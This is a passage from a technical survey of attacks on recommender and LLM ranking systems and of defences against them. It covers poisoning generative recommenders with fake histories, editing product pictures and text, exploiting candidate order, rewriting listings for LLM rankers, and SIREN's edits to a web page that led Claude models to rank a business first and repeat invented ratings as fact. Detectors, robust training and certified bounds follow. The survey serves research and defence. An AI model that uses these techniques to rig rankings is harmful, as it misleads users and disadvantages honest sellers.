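These hit ratios count only histories that end in the trigger, rather than all users. The researchers took users who had chosen the trigger, cut their histories off at that point, and compared the suggestions of the poisoned and clean models. The most popular trigger in the industrial data occurs about 2,300 times in about 45,000 interactions. If about 5% of histories end in it at any given time, a rise of 43 points among them amounts to about 2 points across all users. A less popular trigger would yield less. The test also favours the histories with a trigger, because the others were not designed to change what the model suggests right after it.

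The full attack chooses which items to put before the trigger. It sends short histories to the recommender and keeps those that already lead it to suggest the trigger. It then favours histories that contain items the recommender often suggests and that lead it to rank the trigger highly. With 0.5% fake histories, this raised the industrial result to 36.7 points, compared with 22.7 for the best competing method. With 1% on office products, putting random items before the trigger did about as well.

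Some of the competing methods became weaker when the amount of poison doubled. On office products, for example, filling the histories with popular items gave a rise of 11.5 points at 0.5% poison but only 5.0 points at 1%. Training may therefore vary a lot from run to run, and the paper's settings list only one random seed.

Much of the gain was at the top of the list, as in the bookshop. On the industrial data, AlignPoison added 42.9 points in the top three and 52.9 in the top 50. In one example, a metal clamp rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a user who had bought cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger.

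Zhang and colleagues also ran a detector that spreads suspicion along the links between accounts and items. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, hardly better than guessing. Access may be a harder obstacle for an attacker, because the method needs an interface that accepts any history and returns suggestions. On MicroLens, 100 queries worked nearly as well as an unlimited number, but on an ordinary shopping site the attacker would have to create each history with a real account.

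### VENOMREC: poisoning pictures and text together

VIP5, an older recommender, also generates its answers token by token, but it takes each item's picture and description as input. *VENOMREC* poisons both. The attacker controls 0.1% of users, or 39 in a clothing dataset, who post altered pictures and text about the target item and add it to their histories. The platform then fine-tunes its model on this data.

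One attack promotes an item by changing its picture and text so that its embedding moves toward the average embedding of popular items in the same category. It uses a public model as a stand-in for the recommender to find which words and parts of the picture most influence each other. It then alters those parts of the picture, replaces words to suit the altered picture, and repeats the process, recalculating which parts matter most each time.

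| Share of users with the target in their top 20 | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing attack | 13.3% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| VENOMREC | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |

On the clothing data, the altered histories alone reached 26.7% of users. Adding picture changes raised this to 41.7%, and adding separately chosen text changes raised it to 56.2%. Choosing the picture and text changes together added another 15.5 points. By contrast, Xian and colleagues had gained almost nothing by aligning image and text gradients. This may be because VENOMREC measures both edits in a shared embedding, whereas the image and text coordinates in the earlier test had no common meaning.

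The high exposure may partly reflect short candidate lists. Without an attack, VIP5 ranked a user's next purchase in the top ten for 26% of users on the sports data, compared with less than 3% for Recformer on Amazon sports goods in the 2024 title study. The 26% rate would be remarkably high if VIP5 had ranked all 18,357 items. In a full catalogue, the target would face many more competitors. Like Xian and colleagues, the researchers also changed numerical features directly instead of editing a picture.

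The target still appeared in at least 63.6% of top-20 lists under each of three defences. One defence checked histories and two cleaned up text, but none altered the pictures.

When an attack promoted three or five target items instead of one, the average exposure of each fell because they competed for places in the recommendation list. The combined exposure of five targets may still be greater than that of one.

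### Changing the order of a prompted list

When a single prompt contains all the candidates, editing the target's text can change how the model ranks the other items relative to each other, which can't happen when each item has its own prompt. This is true whether the system asks the model to write out the ranking or scores each candidate by the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of its description. To be promoted, the target has to outrank the particular items that share its prompt.

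The order of the candidates in the prompt affects the result, even though it carries no information about what the user wants. In *Ranked by Position* (July 2026), Zhang, Cheng and Chen measured how much an attacker could gain from this alone. For each of 300 lists of 25 films, they chose a target that the user's later ratings gave no reason to recommend. They then tried 50 random orders and kept the one for which the model ranked the target highest. With Llama-3.2-3B, this moved 12% of the targets from an average position outside the top five into the top five.

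The effect was larger on Amazon data, where the text gave the model less information. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the share was 23% to 39% for fashion and 43% to 57% for books. On the film data, Llama favoured items in the early middle of the prompt, and items in the best position ranked about three places higher than items in the worst.

The study assumes that the attacker is a client of a ranking service who sends in the candidates, and so controls their order, and sees the result. A seller on an ordinary shopping site can't control the order, because the platform assembles the list. If the platform lists candidates in the order its first model chose them, a seller who raises an item's score there may also change the item's place in the prompt, but can't arrange the other 24. A client who receives the ranking could move an item up before showing it to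 anyone, so the attack is most useful to a client when someone else receives the ranking directly or trusts it because it came from the service.

Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of telling the model to ignore the order of the list, but the attack's success rate stayed between 12% and 13%. Training worked better. They added a penalty whenever two orders of the same list produced different scores, which cut the success rate from 12.0% to 0.7% on films and from 48.0% to 6.7% on books. Altering the model so that it had no information about the order cut the rate to zero on both.

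Both remedies made the rankings less accurate. On books, nDCG@10 (1 is a perfect ranking) fell from 0.618 to 0.552 with the penalty and to 0.510 with the altered model. A platform can estimate how vulnerable it is without running an attack, by shuffling its lists and checking how much the rankings change. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, attacks were more successful where rankings were less stable, with a correlation of −0.97 between stability and attack success.

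### Rewriting a product for the ranking model

Sellers control their product text, and editing it to rise in a language model's ranking is called generative engine optimisation. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) compared 15 ways of doing this on 729 targets, in lists of seven to ten items. The prompts asked for a type of product and contained no user history, so the experiment tests search ranking more than personal recommendation.

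The benchmark takes each target's median rank over ten random orders. With ranks $r_b$ before the edit and $r_a$ after it, in a list of *L* items, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

A gain of 1 means a move from last place to first, so a gain of 0.18 in a list of ten is about 1.6 places. The main ranking model was Llama-3.1-8B. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-14B, classified each text as an attempt to influence a ranking or not. Its threshold was set to flag 6% of unedited descriptions.

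| Method | Average gain | Targets moved to first place | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after removing flagged edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search that tests added text on the ranking model, with a Llama attacker | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 |
| The same search with a Qwen attacker | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 |
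| One request for persuasive text, with no feedback | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 |
| StealthRank, which uses the model's gradients | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

White-box access did not help much, because the gradient attacks had optimised their text for one prompt and the benchmark used another. An attacker who knew the platform's real prompt might do better. Feedback from the ranking model helped more. The search method, TAP, asks a language model for additions to the item's description, tests them on the ranking model, and builds on the best. It gained over three times as much as the same attacking model did with a single request.

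The gain also depended on the ranking model. No method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini, which is less than one place in a list of ten. The test procedure mattered even more. Nimase and colleagues scored texts produced by StealthRank's own software, and the average gain was 0.25 when they scored them with that software but 0.05 under the benchmark's procedure. Published success rates from different test scripts are therefore hard to compare.

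On average, the judge separated effective edits from original text well, but a single threshold let many of those edits through. A filter for promotional words caught different edits, including 74% of the combined rewrites. Together, the two filters flagged 10% of the original descriptions and still left TAP's Qwen version with a gain of 0.081.

### SIREN: editing one page that a chatbot reads

A chatbot with web access can recommend restaurants or hotels based on the pages its search returns. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested whether a business could reach first place by changing one of those pages. They used two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

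The researchers asked for the best places or tour operators in a city and saved the pages the search found. They edited a saved copy of one page that mentioned the target business, then gave the model the saved pages in their original order. An attacking model had up to 20 attempts to bring the target to the top and saw the answer after each one. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, such as adding a ranking to the visible text or hiding a claim in a link's title.

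The target ranked first in 62 of 124 trials. With the original pages, it ranked first in none of 160 answers. The researchers then repeated each successful edit ten times in new sessions, and the target ranked first in 80.5% of those answers.

The 50% success rate includes 32 trials of eight techniques that had done well in earlier rounds. In the rounds that used all 23 techniques, the rate was 43%. Repeated attempts also mattered, as only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt.

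False claims and ranked lists in the visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while commands to the model in the same place succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognised such commands and identified the page they came from.

In one trial, Sonnet initially ranked a tour operator outside its top three. General praise hidden in the page's links got the operator only an honourable mention. The attacking model then added a specific, made-up rating and review count, similar to the evidence Sonnet had cited for the operator's rivals. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet's answer described it as "claiming to be" highly ranked. Two attempts later, the operator was first, and Sonnet's answer presented the made-up ranking as fact.

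The experiment covers one provider and eight combinations of query and model, and it starts after the chatbot has found the page. On the live web, a search might not return the edited page, or might return different competitors alongside it. Each new attempt would also have to wait until the search system had read the latest version. Each trial used about 3.6 million tokens on average, mostly to reread the saved pages.

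### SCI-Defense: looking for persuasion

Text that resembles ordinary marketing gets past filters that look for gibberish or hidden commands. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counters attacks on product and web rankings by using a language model to score each candidate from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict.

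If *m* is the highest of the five scores and at least 0.65, the candidate's overall score is at least

$$0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)$$

The defence flags any item that scores at least 0.55. The judge gives scores in steps of 0.1, so a single device at 0.8 is enough to flag an item, because the formula gives 0.59. A single device at 0.7 gives only 0.53. Two simpler checks detect unnatural strings and inflated relevance. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the list and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

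The main test of SCI-Defense used CORE, an attack that repeatedly rewrites an argument or a customer review until the target ranks first. One invented review moved a car engine hose from tenth place to first by describing a search for the right product and criticising named rivals. SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 CORE attacks that had moved a target into the top three, but it did much worse on attacks that don't rely on arguments. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

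| Type of text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| CORE: invented reviews | 96.2% |
| CORE: step-by-step reasoning | 89.6% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
| Invented statistics | 2.7% |
| Repeated search terms | 1.9% |
| A list of every possible user and use | 0.8% |

The attacks that SCI-Defense missed were generally weaker. For example, a single rewrite with invented statistics improved the target's rank in only 14% of cases. But SIREN's tour operator rose in the ranking with this kind of invented evidence, and neither paper tests SCI-Defense on SIREN's pages. SCI-Defense also detected a smaller share of CORE attacks on web pages than on products. On web pages, it caught 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of review attacks. Caville and colleagues suggest checking whether independent sources support a claim, which would address invented ratings more directly.

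CORE's texts were also unusually long. A filter that measured only length caught 87% of the reasoning attacks and 80% of the review attacks, with 1.1% false alarms. To check that SCI-Defense was detecting more than length, Yu and colleagues cut the attacked descriptions to the length of honest ones. The judge could still tell many of them apart from honest descriptions, but most scored below the detection threshold. The shortened attacks put the target in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full versions. SCI-Defense reduced the shortened attacks' success rate only to between 15% and 19%.

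Rewriting every description in neutral language, or cutting every description short, blocked nearly as many CORE attacks as SCI-Defense did. But these methods pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of genuine listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Even so, SCI-Defense has a false alarm rate of 1.2%, so if 100 of 100,000 listings contained CORE-style attacks, it would flag about 93 of them along with some 1,200 honest listings.

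GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and was the main judge, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. None of the attacks was optimised against the five devices. An attacker who knew about the devices could try to keep each one below 0.8.

### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were old by late 2026. VENOMREC's main tests used T5-small, from 2019. AlignPoison used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, both from 2024, and GEO-Bench and SCI-Defense also used models from that year. The order study included Qwen3, from 2025. The most recent model in any of the tests was Sonnet 5, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026. Small models may still be relevant to shops and video platforms, which have to produce recommendations cheaply for many users.

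The results don't show that larger models are always safer. In the order study, the attack's success did not fall steadily as the Qwen3 models grew. In SIREN's rounds with all 23 techniques, the target reached first place in 28 of 46 trials with Haiku but 12 of 46 with Sonnet, although the two models had found different pages.

A further test gave both models the same pages for a query about vegan pizza. Edits developed against Haiku put the target first in all of Haiku's answers but only 17.5% of Sonnet's. Edits developed against Sonnet put it first in 83% of Sonnet's answers and all of Haiku's. The models ran with different settings, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone. For this query, testing the Haiku edits only on Haiku, the weaker model, would have greatly overstated how well they worked on Sonnet.

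## Detection, robust training and certified limits

Most defences against poisoning look for suspicious accounts, though SIM looks for suspicious items and SCI-Defense for suspicious text. A platform that finds the fake accounts can leave them out of the training data without knowing which item they were promoting.

### Finding fake accounts

A detector starts with features of each account, such as how many items it has rated, when it rated them and how far its ratings differ from other people's. Suppose a fake account gives 5 stars to an obscure film that averages 2, and rates 14 popular films half a star away from their averages. Its average deviation is 0.67 stars. A genuine user who rates 15 popular films, each half a star from its average, has a deviation of 0.5, which is not much lower. Dividing each deviation by the film's number of ratings before averaging makes the difference clearer.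 If the obscure film has 4 ratings and each popular film has 200, the fake account scores 0.052 and the genuine user 0.0025. But a genuine fan of the obscure film with the same ratings would also score 0.052.

Some detectors also use the graph of accounts and items. If fifty accounts have all bought the same obscure book and share many other purchases, they form an unusually dense cluster, even when each account looks ordinary on its own. Attackers can respond by giving each account different filler items. The graph detector in the AlignPoison study caught almost none of the fake histories.

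Like SCI-Defense, even a good detector raises many false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million genuine users and 1,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It flags 900 fake accounts and 10,000 genuine ones, so 92% of the flagged accounts are genuine. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for even half of the flagged accounts to be fake. The detector that Fang and colleagues trained in 2018 had the same problem on the Amazon data, where its error rates imply that it caught about 40 fake accounts and flagged about 355 genuine users.

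A second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example, a second check with the same error rates would leave 810 fakes and only 100 genuine users flagged by both. Two detectors that look at ratings would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check would need a different kind of evidence, such as payment records.

Instead of deleting suspicious accounts, a platform can reduce their influence. GraphRfi, a graph recommender from 2020, estimates the probability $q_u$ that user *u* is genuine and trains on the weighted rating errors

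$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i)} q_u\,(\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui})^2$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings. A genuine user with a $q_u$ of 0.6 still influences the model, so a false alarm does less harm than deletion would.

GraphRfi learns $q_u$ from accounts already labelled as fake or normal. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) showed that if the platform labels a fake account as normal, training teaches the detector to treat it as normal. In their tests, the suspicion scores of such accounts kept falling during training until they were close to those of genuine users.

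Their remedy, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain. An account labelled fake starts with a 99% probability of being fake, and one labelled normal starts with 20%. A neural network then estimates this probability from the account's ratings and connections. When the network is confident, PDR moves the starting probability a twentieth of the way towards the network's estimate. If that estimate stays at 90%, an account that starts at 20% moves to 23.5% after one adjustment and passes 50% after 11.

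Lai and colleagues tested PDR against their own attack, MetaC. Each fake account starts with five probabilities for every item, one for each star rating. The attack adjusts these probabilities according to their effect on the recommender during training, then keeps the account's 15 most certain ratings. The table shows how often five randomly chosen targets appeared in top-10 lists from matrix factorisation, with 2% fake users. PoisonT is an earlier attack, from 2021. The "fixed labels" column is for a detector that treats its labels as correct, as GraphRfi does.

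| Average HR@10 of the targets | No attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, PoisonT | 21.4% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Yelp, MetaC | 21.4% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Amazon films, PoisonT | 18.3% | 40.7% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Amazon films, MetaC | 18.3% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

PDR did better than fixed labels in every comparison, but most of the protection against MetaC came from simply having a detector. The targets' high hit rates before the attack suggest these lists were barely personalised. On the Amazon data, their average HR@50 before the attack was exactly 0.200, which would happen if one of the five targets was in everyone's top 50 and the other four were in no one's. In that case, an HR@10 of 55.7% under PDR means MetaC still got the equivalent of nearly two more targets into every list.

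Lai and colleagues also gave the defender an advantage in these tests by assuming that the platform had already identified 30% of the injected accounts. Deleting those accounts sometimes worked no better than leaving GraphRfi unchanged, probably because the detector lost them as training examples.

"Adaptive" in the paper's title describes the detector, which revises its labels. The attacker did not adapt to the detector in the reported tests, which use profiles optimised against models without PDR. An attacker who knew about PDR could add a term to MetaC that rewards a high $q_u$, and PDR, like SIM, might then do worse.

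### Training against the worst small change

Robust training doesn't try to identify fake accounts. It aims to produce a model whose recommendations change little when its embeddings shift. Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced the best-known version, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), in 2018. APR adds a second loss to the usual one:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

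Here $\Theta$ is the set of all embeddings and $L$ is a ranking loss such as BPR's. The inner problem is to find the shift $\Delta$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that increases $L$ the most. The outer problem is to adjust the embeddings so that the recommender ranks well both with and without that shift. As in sharpness-aware poisoning, a single gradient step of length $\epsilon$ usually replaces the exact solution to the inner problem.

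In the bookshop, Ana's embedding is (2.0, 0.2), and P, which Ana owns, leads S by 2.34 points. Ordinary BPR now gives this comparison a weight of only 0.09, so it barely widens the lead any further. Shifting P's embedding by 0.5 in the worst direction cuts the lead to about 1.33 and raises the weight to 0.21, so APR keeps widening the lead.

APR protects Ana's list only indirectly, because BPR compares items Ana has bought with items she hasn't, while a promoted book competes with other books she hasn't bought. The added loss also applies to fake accounts. APR treats their purchases of the target as genuine preferences and trains the model to make those preferences robust too.

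Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tried to explain why adversarial training often improves accuracy even without an attack. They analysed a recommender with a single item that every user either likes or dislikes. They proved that, after some ordinary training, one round of adversarial training leaves a smaller chance of a wrong prediction than another ordinary round would. The result also holds with fake users in the data, as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough and users' tastes are clear enough.

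With only one item, however, there are no competitors and no cut-off score to beat. Part of the advantage may also come from faster training, because even with $\epsilon = 0$ the combined loss would weight every example by $1 + \lambda$, making each step larger.

The analysis suggests that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger shifts, so Zhang and colleagues proposed PamaCF, which gives each user a separate limit. A user whose embedding has average length gets half of a common maximum, and a user with an embedding twice as long gets 73%. They tested both methods with matrix factorisation on the Gowalla check-in data. The promoted items had not been in any user's top 50.

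| Users with the average target in their top 50 | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.070% |
| Bandwagon profiles | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.064% |
| DP attack (optimised) | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| Rev attack (optimised) | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |

On Gowalla, APR raised the targets' average exposure in three of the four attacks, although the increases were within the variation between runs. It reduced exposure in all four attacks on a Yelp dataset. PamaCF reduced exposure in every attack. But the strongest of these attacks reached only about one Gowalla user in 400, so the results don't show how well either method would work against a highly damaging attack.

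On clean Gowalla data, APR raised top-20 recall from 11.4% to 13.1% and PamaCF raised it to 13.5%, so a platform could adopt either method for accuracy alone.

### Robust training for images and text

The same min-max approach can protect a model against edited listings. AMR shifts the image features during training, and Xian and colleagues' UAT-MC shifts the image and text embeddings together. For each comparison between a chosen and an unchosen item, UAT-MC moves both items' embeddings by up to 10% of their length, in the direction that most increases the loss. It then trains the model to rank both the original and the shifted items correctly. The platform can't know which listing a seller will edit, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target.

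In its developers' tests, UAT-MC worked well against most attacks of the same size. For VBPR, the strongest attack put the average target in 7.28% of users' top-50 lists for sports goods without the defence and 0.026% with it. For clothing, the figure fell from 1.44% to 0.038%, but for baby products it fell only from 4.14% to 1.54%. The defence reduced ranking quality (NDCG@10) by 6% to 16% across six combinations of model and dataset. Most of the protection came from the shifts. Aligning the image and text gradients made a large difference only for VBPR on clothing, where exposure was still 0.31% without it.

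An attacker who edits a real cover or title doesn't have to stay within 10%. Wang and colleagues found in their November 2026 paper on REAP that real edits moved the features much further than any training limit that kept the recommendations accurate. They compared several defences by running REAP's search for captions, stickers and hashtags on each defended model, so the attacker could adapt to the defence.

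The comparison includes "strategic training", a version of robust training designed to be as strong as possible. It used a pool of about 96,000 edited listings. Every three rounds, it selected the edits that the current model overrated most, then trained the model to keep the target audience's average score the same after those edits. Another term in the training objective kept the model responsive to real changes in the video.

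| Defence | REAP's gain, in percentile points | NDCG@10, older videos | Recall@100, new videos | Gain from replacing half the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 0.0475 | 11.3% | 9.8 |
| Training on random edits | 23.3 | 0.0463 | 11.5% | 9.8 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 0.0413 | 14.2% | 19.3 |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 0.0409 | 11.4% | 14.2 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 0.0304 | 14.9% | 24.6 |
| Using only the video's body | 0 | 0.0210 | 17.0% | 23.6 |

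On older videos, UAT-MC's NDCG@10 was 13% lower than the undefended model's and AMR's was 36% lower, but both methods improved recommendations of new videos. A possible explanation is in the last column, which shows how far a video rose among a group of users when half of its footage came from a video popular with that group. AMR raised these videos about as much as a model that used only the footage, which suggests that it resisted REAP largely by learning to ignore covers and titles.

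In a further test with new keywords and fonts, AMR and UAT-MC did no better than no defence. REAP gained 18.9 points against AMR, 19.5 against UAT-MC, and about 18 against undefended models. Strategic training cut the gain to 10.0 points. The AMR result is puzzling, because a model that mostly ignores covers and titles shouldn't be so sensitive to a new font. Wang and colleagues also trained weaker versions of AMR and UAT-MC, which barely reduced REAP's gain in the main test (from 32.0 to 30.4 and 30.2). If they used those versions in the test with new keywords and fonts, we can learn little from it about the stronger ones.

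A defence can also achieve a low attack gain by penalising everyone who edits a cover. When Wang and colleagues changed strategic training to penalise only increases in score, the model learned to detect edits whether or not they were misleading. REAP's edits lowered the videos' ranks by 22.7 points on average, but a creator who repeated the video's own title on its cover also lost 39.6 points among people who had commented on the video, compared with 6.7 under normal strategic training.

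### PORE: outvoting the fake accounts

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried. A certificate instead covers every attack within a stated budget. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents one against fake accounts.

PORE draws a random sample of users, trains a separate recommender on their ratings alone, and counts its top recommendation for each of them as a vote. It repeats this many times and shows each user the ten items with the most votes. A sample without fake accounts produces the same votes as before the attack, whatever ratings the attacker chose. If enough samples are clean, some of the original items must stay on the list. The certificate guarantees that at least *r* of a user's ten recommendations will remain after an attacker adds *e* fake accounts, each of which may rate any number of items.

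The limit depends on how many samples the fake accounts get into. Take a platform with *n* genuine users and samples of *s* users. Among the possible samples that include a particular genuine user, the number with at least one fake account, for every clean one, is

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}} - 1$$

Suppose the clean samples produce *V* votes on the user's recommendations. The attacker controls up to $\rho V$ votes and can give them to any items. To leave fewer than *r* of the original ten items on the list, the attacker has to lift 11 − *r* other items above the original item with the *r*-th most votes. That item has at most *V*/*r* votes, so (11 − *r*)*V*/*r* votes are always enough. PORE can therefore guarantee *r* items only if *r* is less than 11/(1 + $\rho$).

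With the default samples of 200 from a MovieLens dataset of 943 users, this gives the following limits.

| Fake accounts | Contaminated samples for each clean one | Most items that PORE could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1 of 10 |
| 11 | 12.4 | none |

These are best cases, and the real guarantees are smaller when votes are spread over many items. On a dataset with 6,040 users and samples of 500, 30 fake accounts (0.5% of users) are enough to remove the guarantee entirely, and many published attacks use 1%. With smaller samples of 50 from the 943 users, the limit for ten fake accounts rises from one item to six, but each recommender then learns from only 50 people's ratings.

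The voting itself has little effect on accuracy. With samples somewhat larger than the default, users liked 33.3% of the top-10 recommendations on the smaller dataset, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On the larger dataset, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders by default, because proving a useful guarantee requires precise estimates of the vote shares. For a dataset with ten million ratings, they reduced the number to 1,000. The calculation also assumes clean data, so a platform that already has fake accounts can't certify what its lists would have been without them.

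PORE limits how much of a recommendation list an attack can replace, but it does not limit how many lists a chosen item can enter. Even a strong guarantee of this kind may therefore not stop a seller from promoting one item. If nine of each user's ten recommendations are certain to survive an attack, the promoted item can still take the remaining place in every list and reach a hit ratio of 100%. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against promotion to future work.

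### RobustMask: hiding words before ranking

Certificates for edited text can address promotion directly. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) aimed to prove that changing a limited number of words in a text ranked outside the top K could not move it into the top K. They ranked passages for web searches, but the same method could apply to product descriptions that a language model scores one at a time.

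RobustMask makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each one, and averages the ranking model's scores for the copies. If the attacker has changed only a few words, some copies hide all of them and score exactly the same as before. For a text of *T* words with *k* left visible, the share of copies in which at least one of *R* changed words is visible is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

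Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average can rise by at most $\Delta$. If the item ranked $K$th leads the target by more than $\Delta$, no change to $R$ words can move the target above it.

If a description has 50 words, five of them visible in each copy, and the attacker changes three words, $\Delta$ is 0.28, so the item in place K must lead by more than 0.28. If the attacker changes 15 words, or 30% of the text, the required lead rises to 0.85, and few pairs of neighbouring items are likely to be that far apart. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the model less text to use.

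The published bound requires a far smaller lead because its proof contains an error. The proof multiplies $\Delta$ by the average score of the affected copies, which is reasonable, but then also by the probability of drawing any particular mask. $\Delta$ already accounts for that probability. The example has more than two million possible masks, so the extra factor reduces the required lead for three changed words from 0.28 to about 0.0000001.

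The published bound is wrong even for a two-word text. Suppose each copy shows one word, and the score is 1 if that word is the attacker's and 0 otherwise. Changing one word raises the average from 0 to 0.5, but the formula allows a rise of at most 0.25. Liu and colleagues also estimate the average score of the affected copies from random samples, which doesn't give an upper limit for the worst edit. The proof therefore doesn't support their claim to have certified more than 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to 30% of the text.

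RobustMask may still be useful as an ordinary defence. On a set of web-search questions, stuffing a passage with the search terms succeeded in 93% of attempts against an undefended BERT ranker and in 33% when RobustMask hid 60% of the words. For PRADA, which replaces individual words, the rate fell from 79% to 33%. Both attacks changed at most 5% of the text. Masking hardly affected ranking quality on the large MS MARCO dataset, where NDCG@10 was 40.3 with it and 40.4 without it. But the system has to score many masked copies of every passage, between 50 and 200 in the experiments.

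Even with a correct bound, the guarantee would cover only changes to the target's own words, not fake accounts, edited pictures, or a prompt in which the target's text can change how the model ranks competing items.

### Evidence-First Ranking: limiting what a cover can do

In the REAP comparison, the model that used only a video's body recommended new videos better than any model that also used covers and titles. Wang and colleagues built a simpler approach, Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), on this result. EFR scores a new video mainly from 16 frames spread over its length, after blurring any text in them. The cover and title can adjust the score only within a fixed limit.

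If $\hat{z}$ is the embedding of the video's body, rescaled to length 1, the final embedding is

$$z = \hat{z} + \gamma\, g\, r$$

Here $r$ is calculated from the cover and title and has a length of at most 1. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and should be low when the cover and title don't match the footage. Users' embeddings have length 1, so the cover and title can't move any score by more than $\gamma$, whatever the value of $g$. If the body alone scores 0.30 with a user and $\gamma$ is 0.02, no caption, sticker or hashtag can raise the score above 0.32.

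The number of places a video can gain depends on how many other videos have scores in that range. EFR can count these videos for each user to convert the limit on scores into a limit on ranks. The table compares this certified limit with what REAP achieved.

| | REAP's gain | Certified limit on the gain | NDCG@10, older videos | Recall@100, new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | none | 0.0469 | 11.3% |
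| Body only ($\gamma$ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0454 | 16.4% |
| EFR, $\gamma$ = 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.0451 | 17.0% |
| EFR, $\gamma$ = 0.05 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 0.0452 | 16.8% |
| EFR, $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 0.0458 | 15.6% |
| EFR, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 0.0465 | 14.1% |

With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the certified limit is close to what the attack achieved. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen 0.1 before they saw any results, and at that setting REAP gained slightly more against EFR than it had against UAT-MC. EFR's advantage at 0.1 is that it lowered NDCG@10 by only about 2%.

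EFR avoids most of the accuracy loss by ranking older videos with the platform's usual model, which uses covers and titles. This produces two rankings whose scores aren't comparable, so EFR merges them by each video's percentile in its own ranking. When Wang and colleagues merged standardised scores instead, new videos took 46% of the top-10 places and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

The certified limits in the table apply to a video's average gain in rank, not to how often it appears. In a catalogue of 19,738 videos, a gain of 7.5 points is about 1,480 places, enough to move some videos from far down a list to the top. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, REAP still raised the share of target users with the video in their top 500 from 3.3% to 5.0%, compared with a rise from 1.6% to 12.8% without a defence.

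The results also depend on the data and the model. On a second short-video dataset, EFR cut REAP's gain from 31.6 points to 5.0 but didn't improve recommendations of new videos. When the usual model also used video IDs, strategic training limited REAP's gain to 4.8 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 1%, while EFR limited the gain to 5.4 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 5%. Robust training therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy much, but strategic training provided no useful guarantee.

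An attacker who knows about EFR can edit the video itself, which the certificate doesn't cover. Replacing 5% of a video with popular footage gained about 3.4 points, and replacing half gained about 24. Wang and colleagues argue that a recommender should respond when a video's content changes, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem.

The guarantee also doesn't cover fake accounts, which may offer a way around it. Once a video has enough interactions to count as older, EFR passes it to the usual model, where its cover and title again have their full effect. A creator who could buy those first interactions would have to get past EFR only for a short time.

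## What has been observed on live platforms

Nearly all the results so far come from stored data or saved pages, where researchers can run the same system with and without an attack. Outsiders can't do that on a live platform, and any attack that succeeds there changes what real people see. Few researchers have tried attacking one. Most of the evidence from real services comes from observing sellers, fans and marketers, and it often shows only that someone tried to change the recommendations.

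### Fake co-visits on five services

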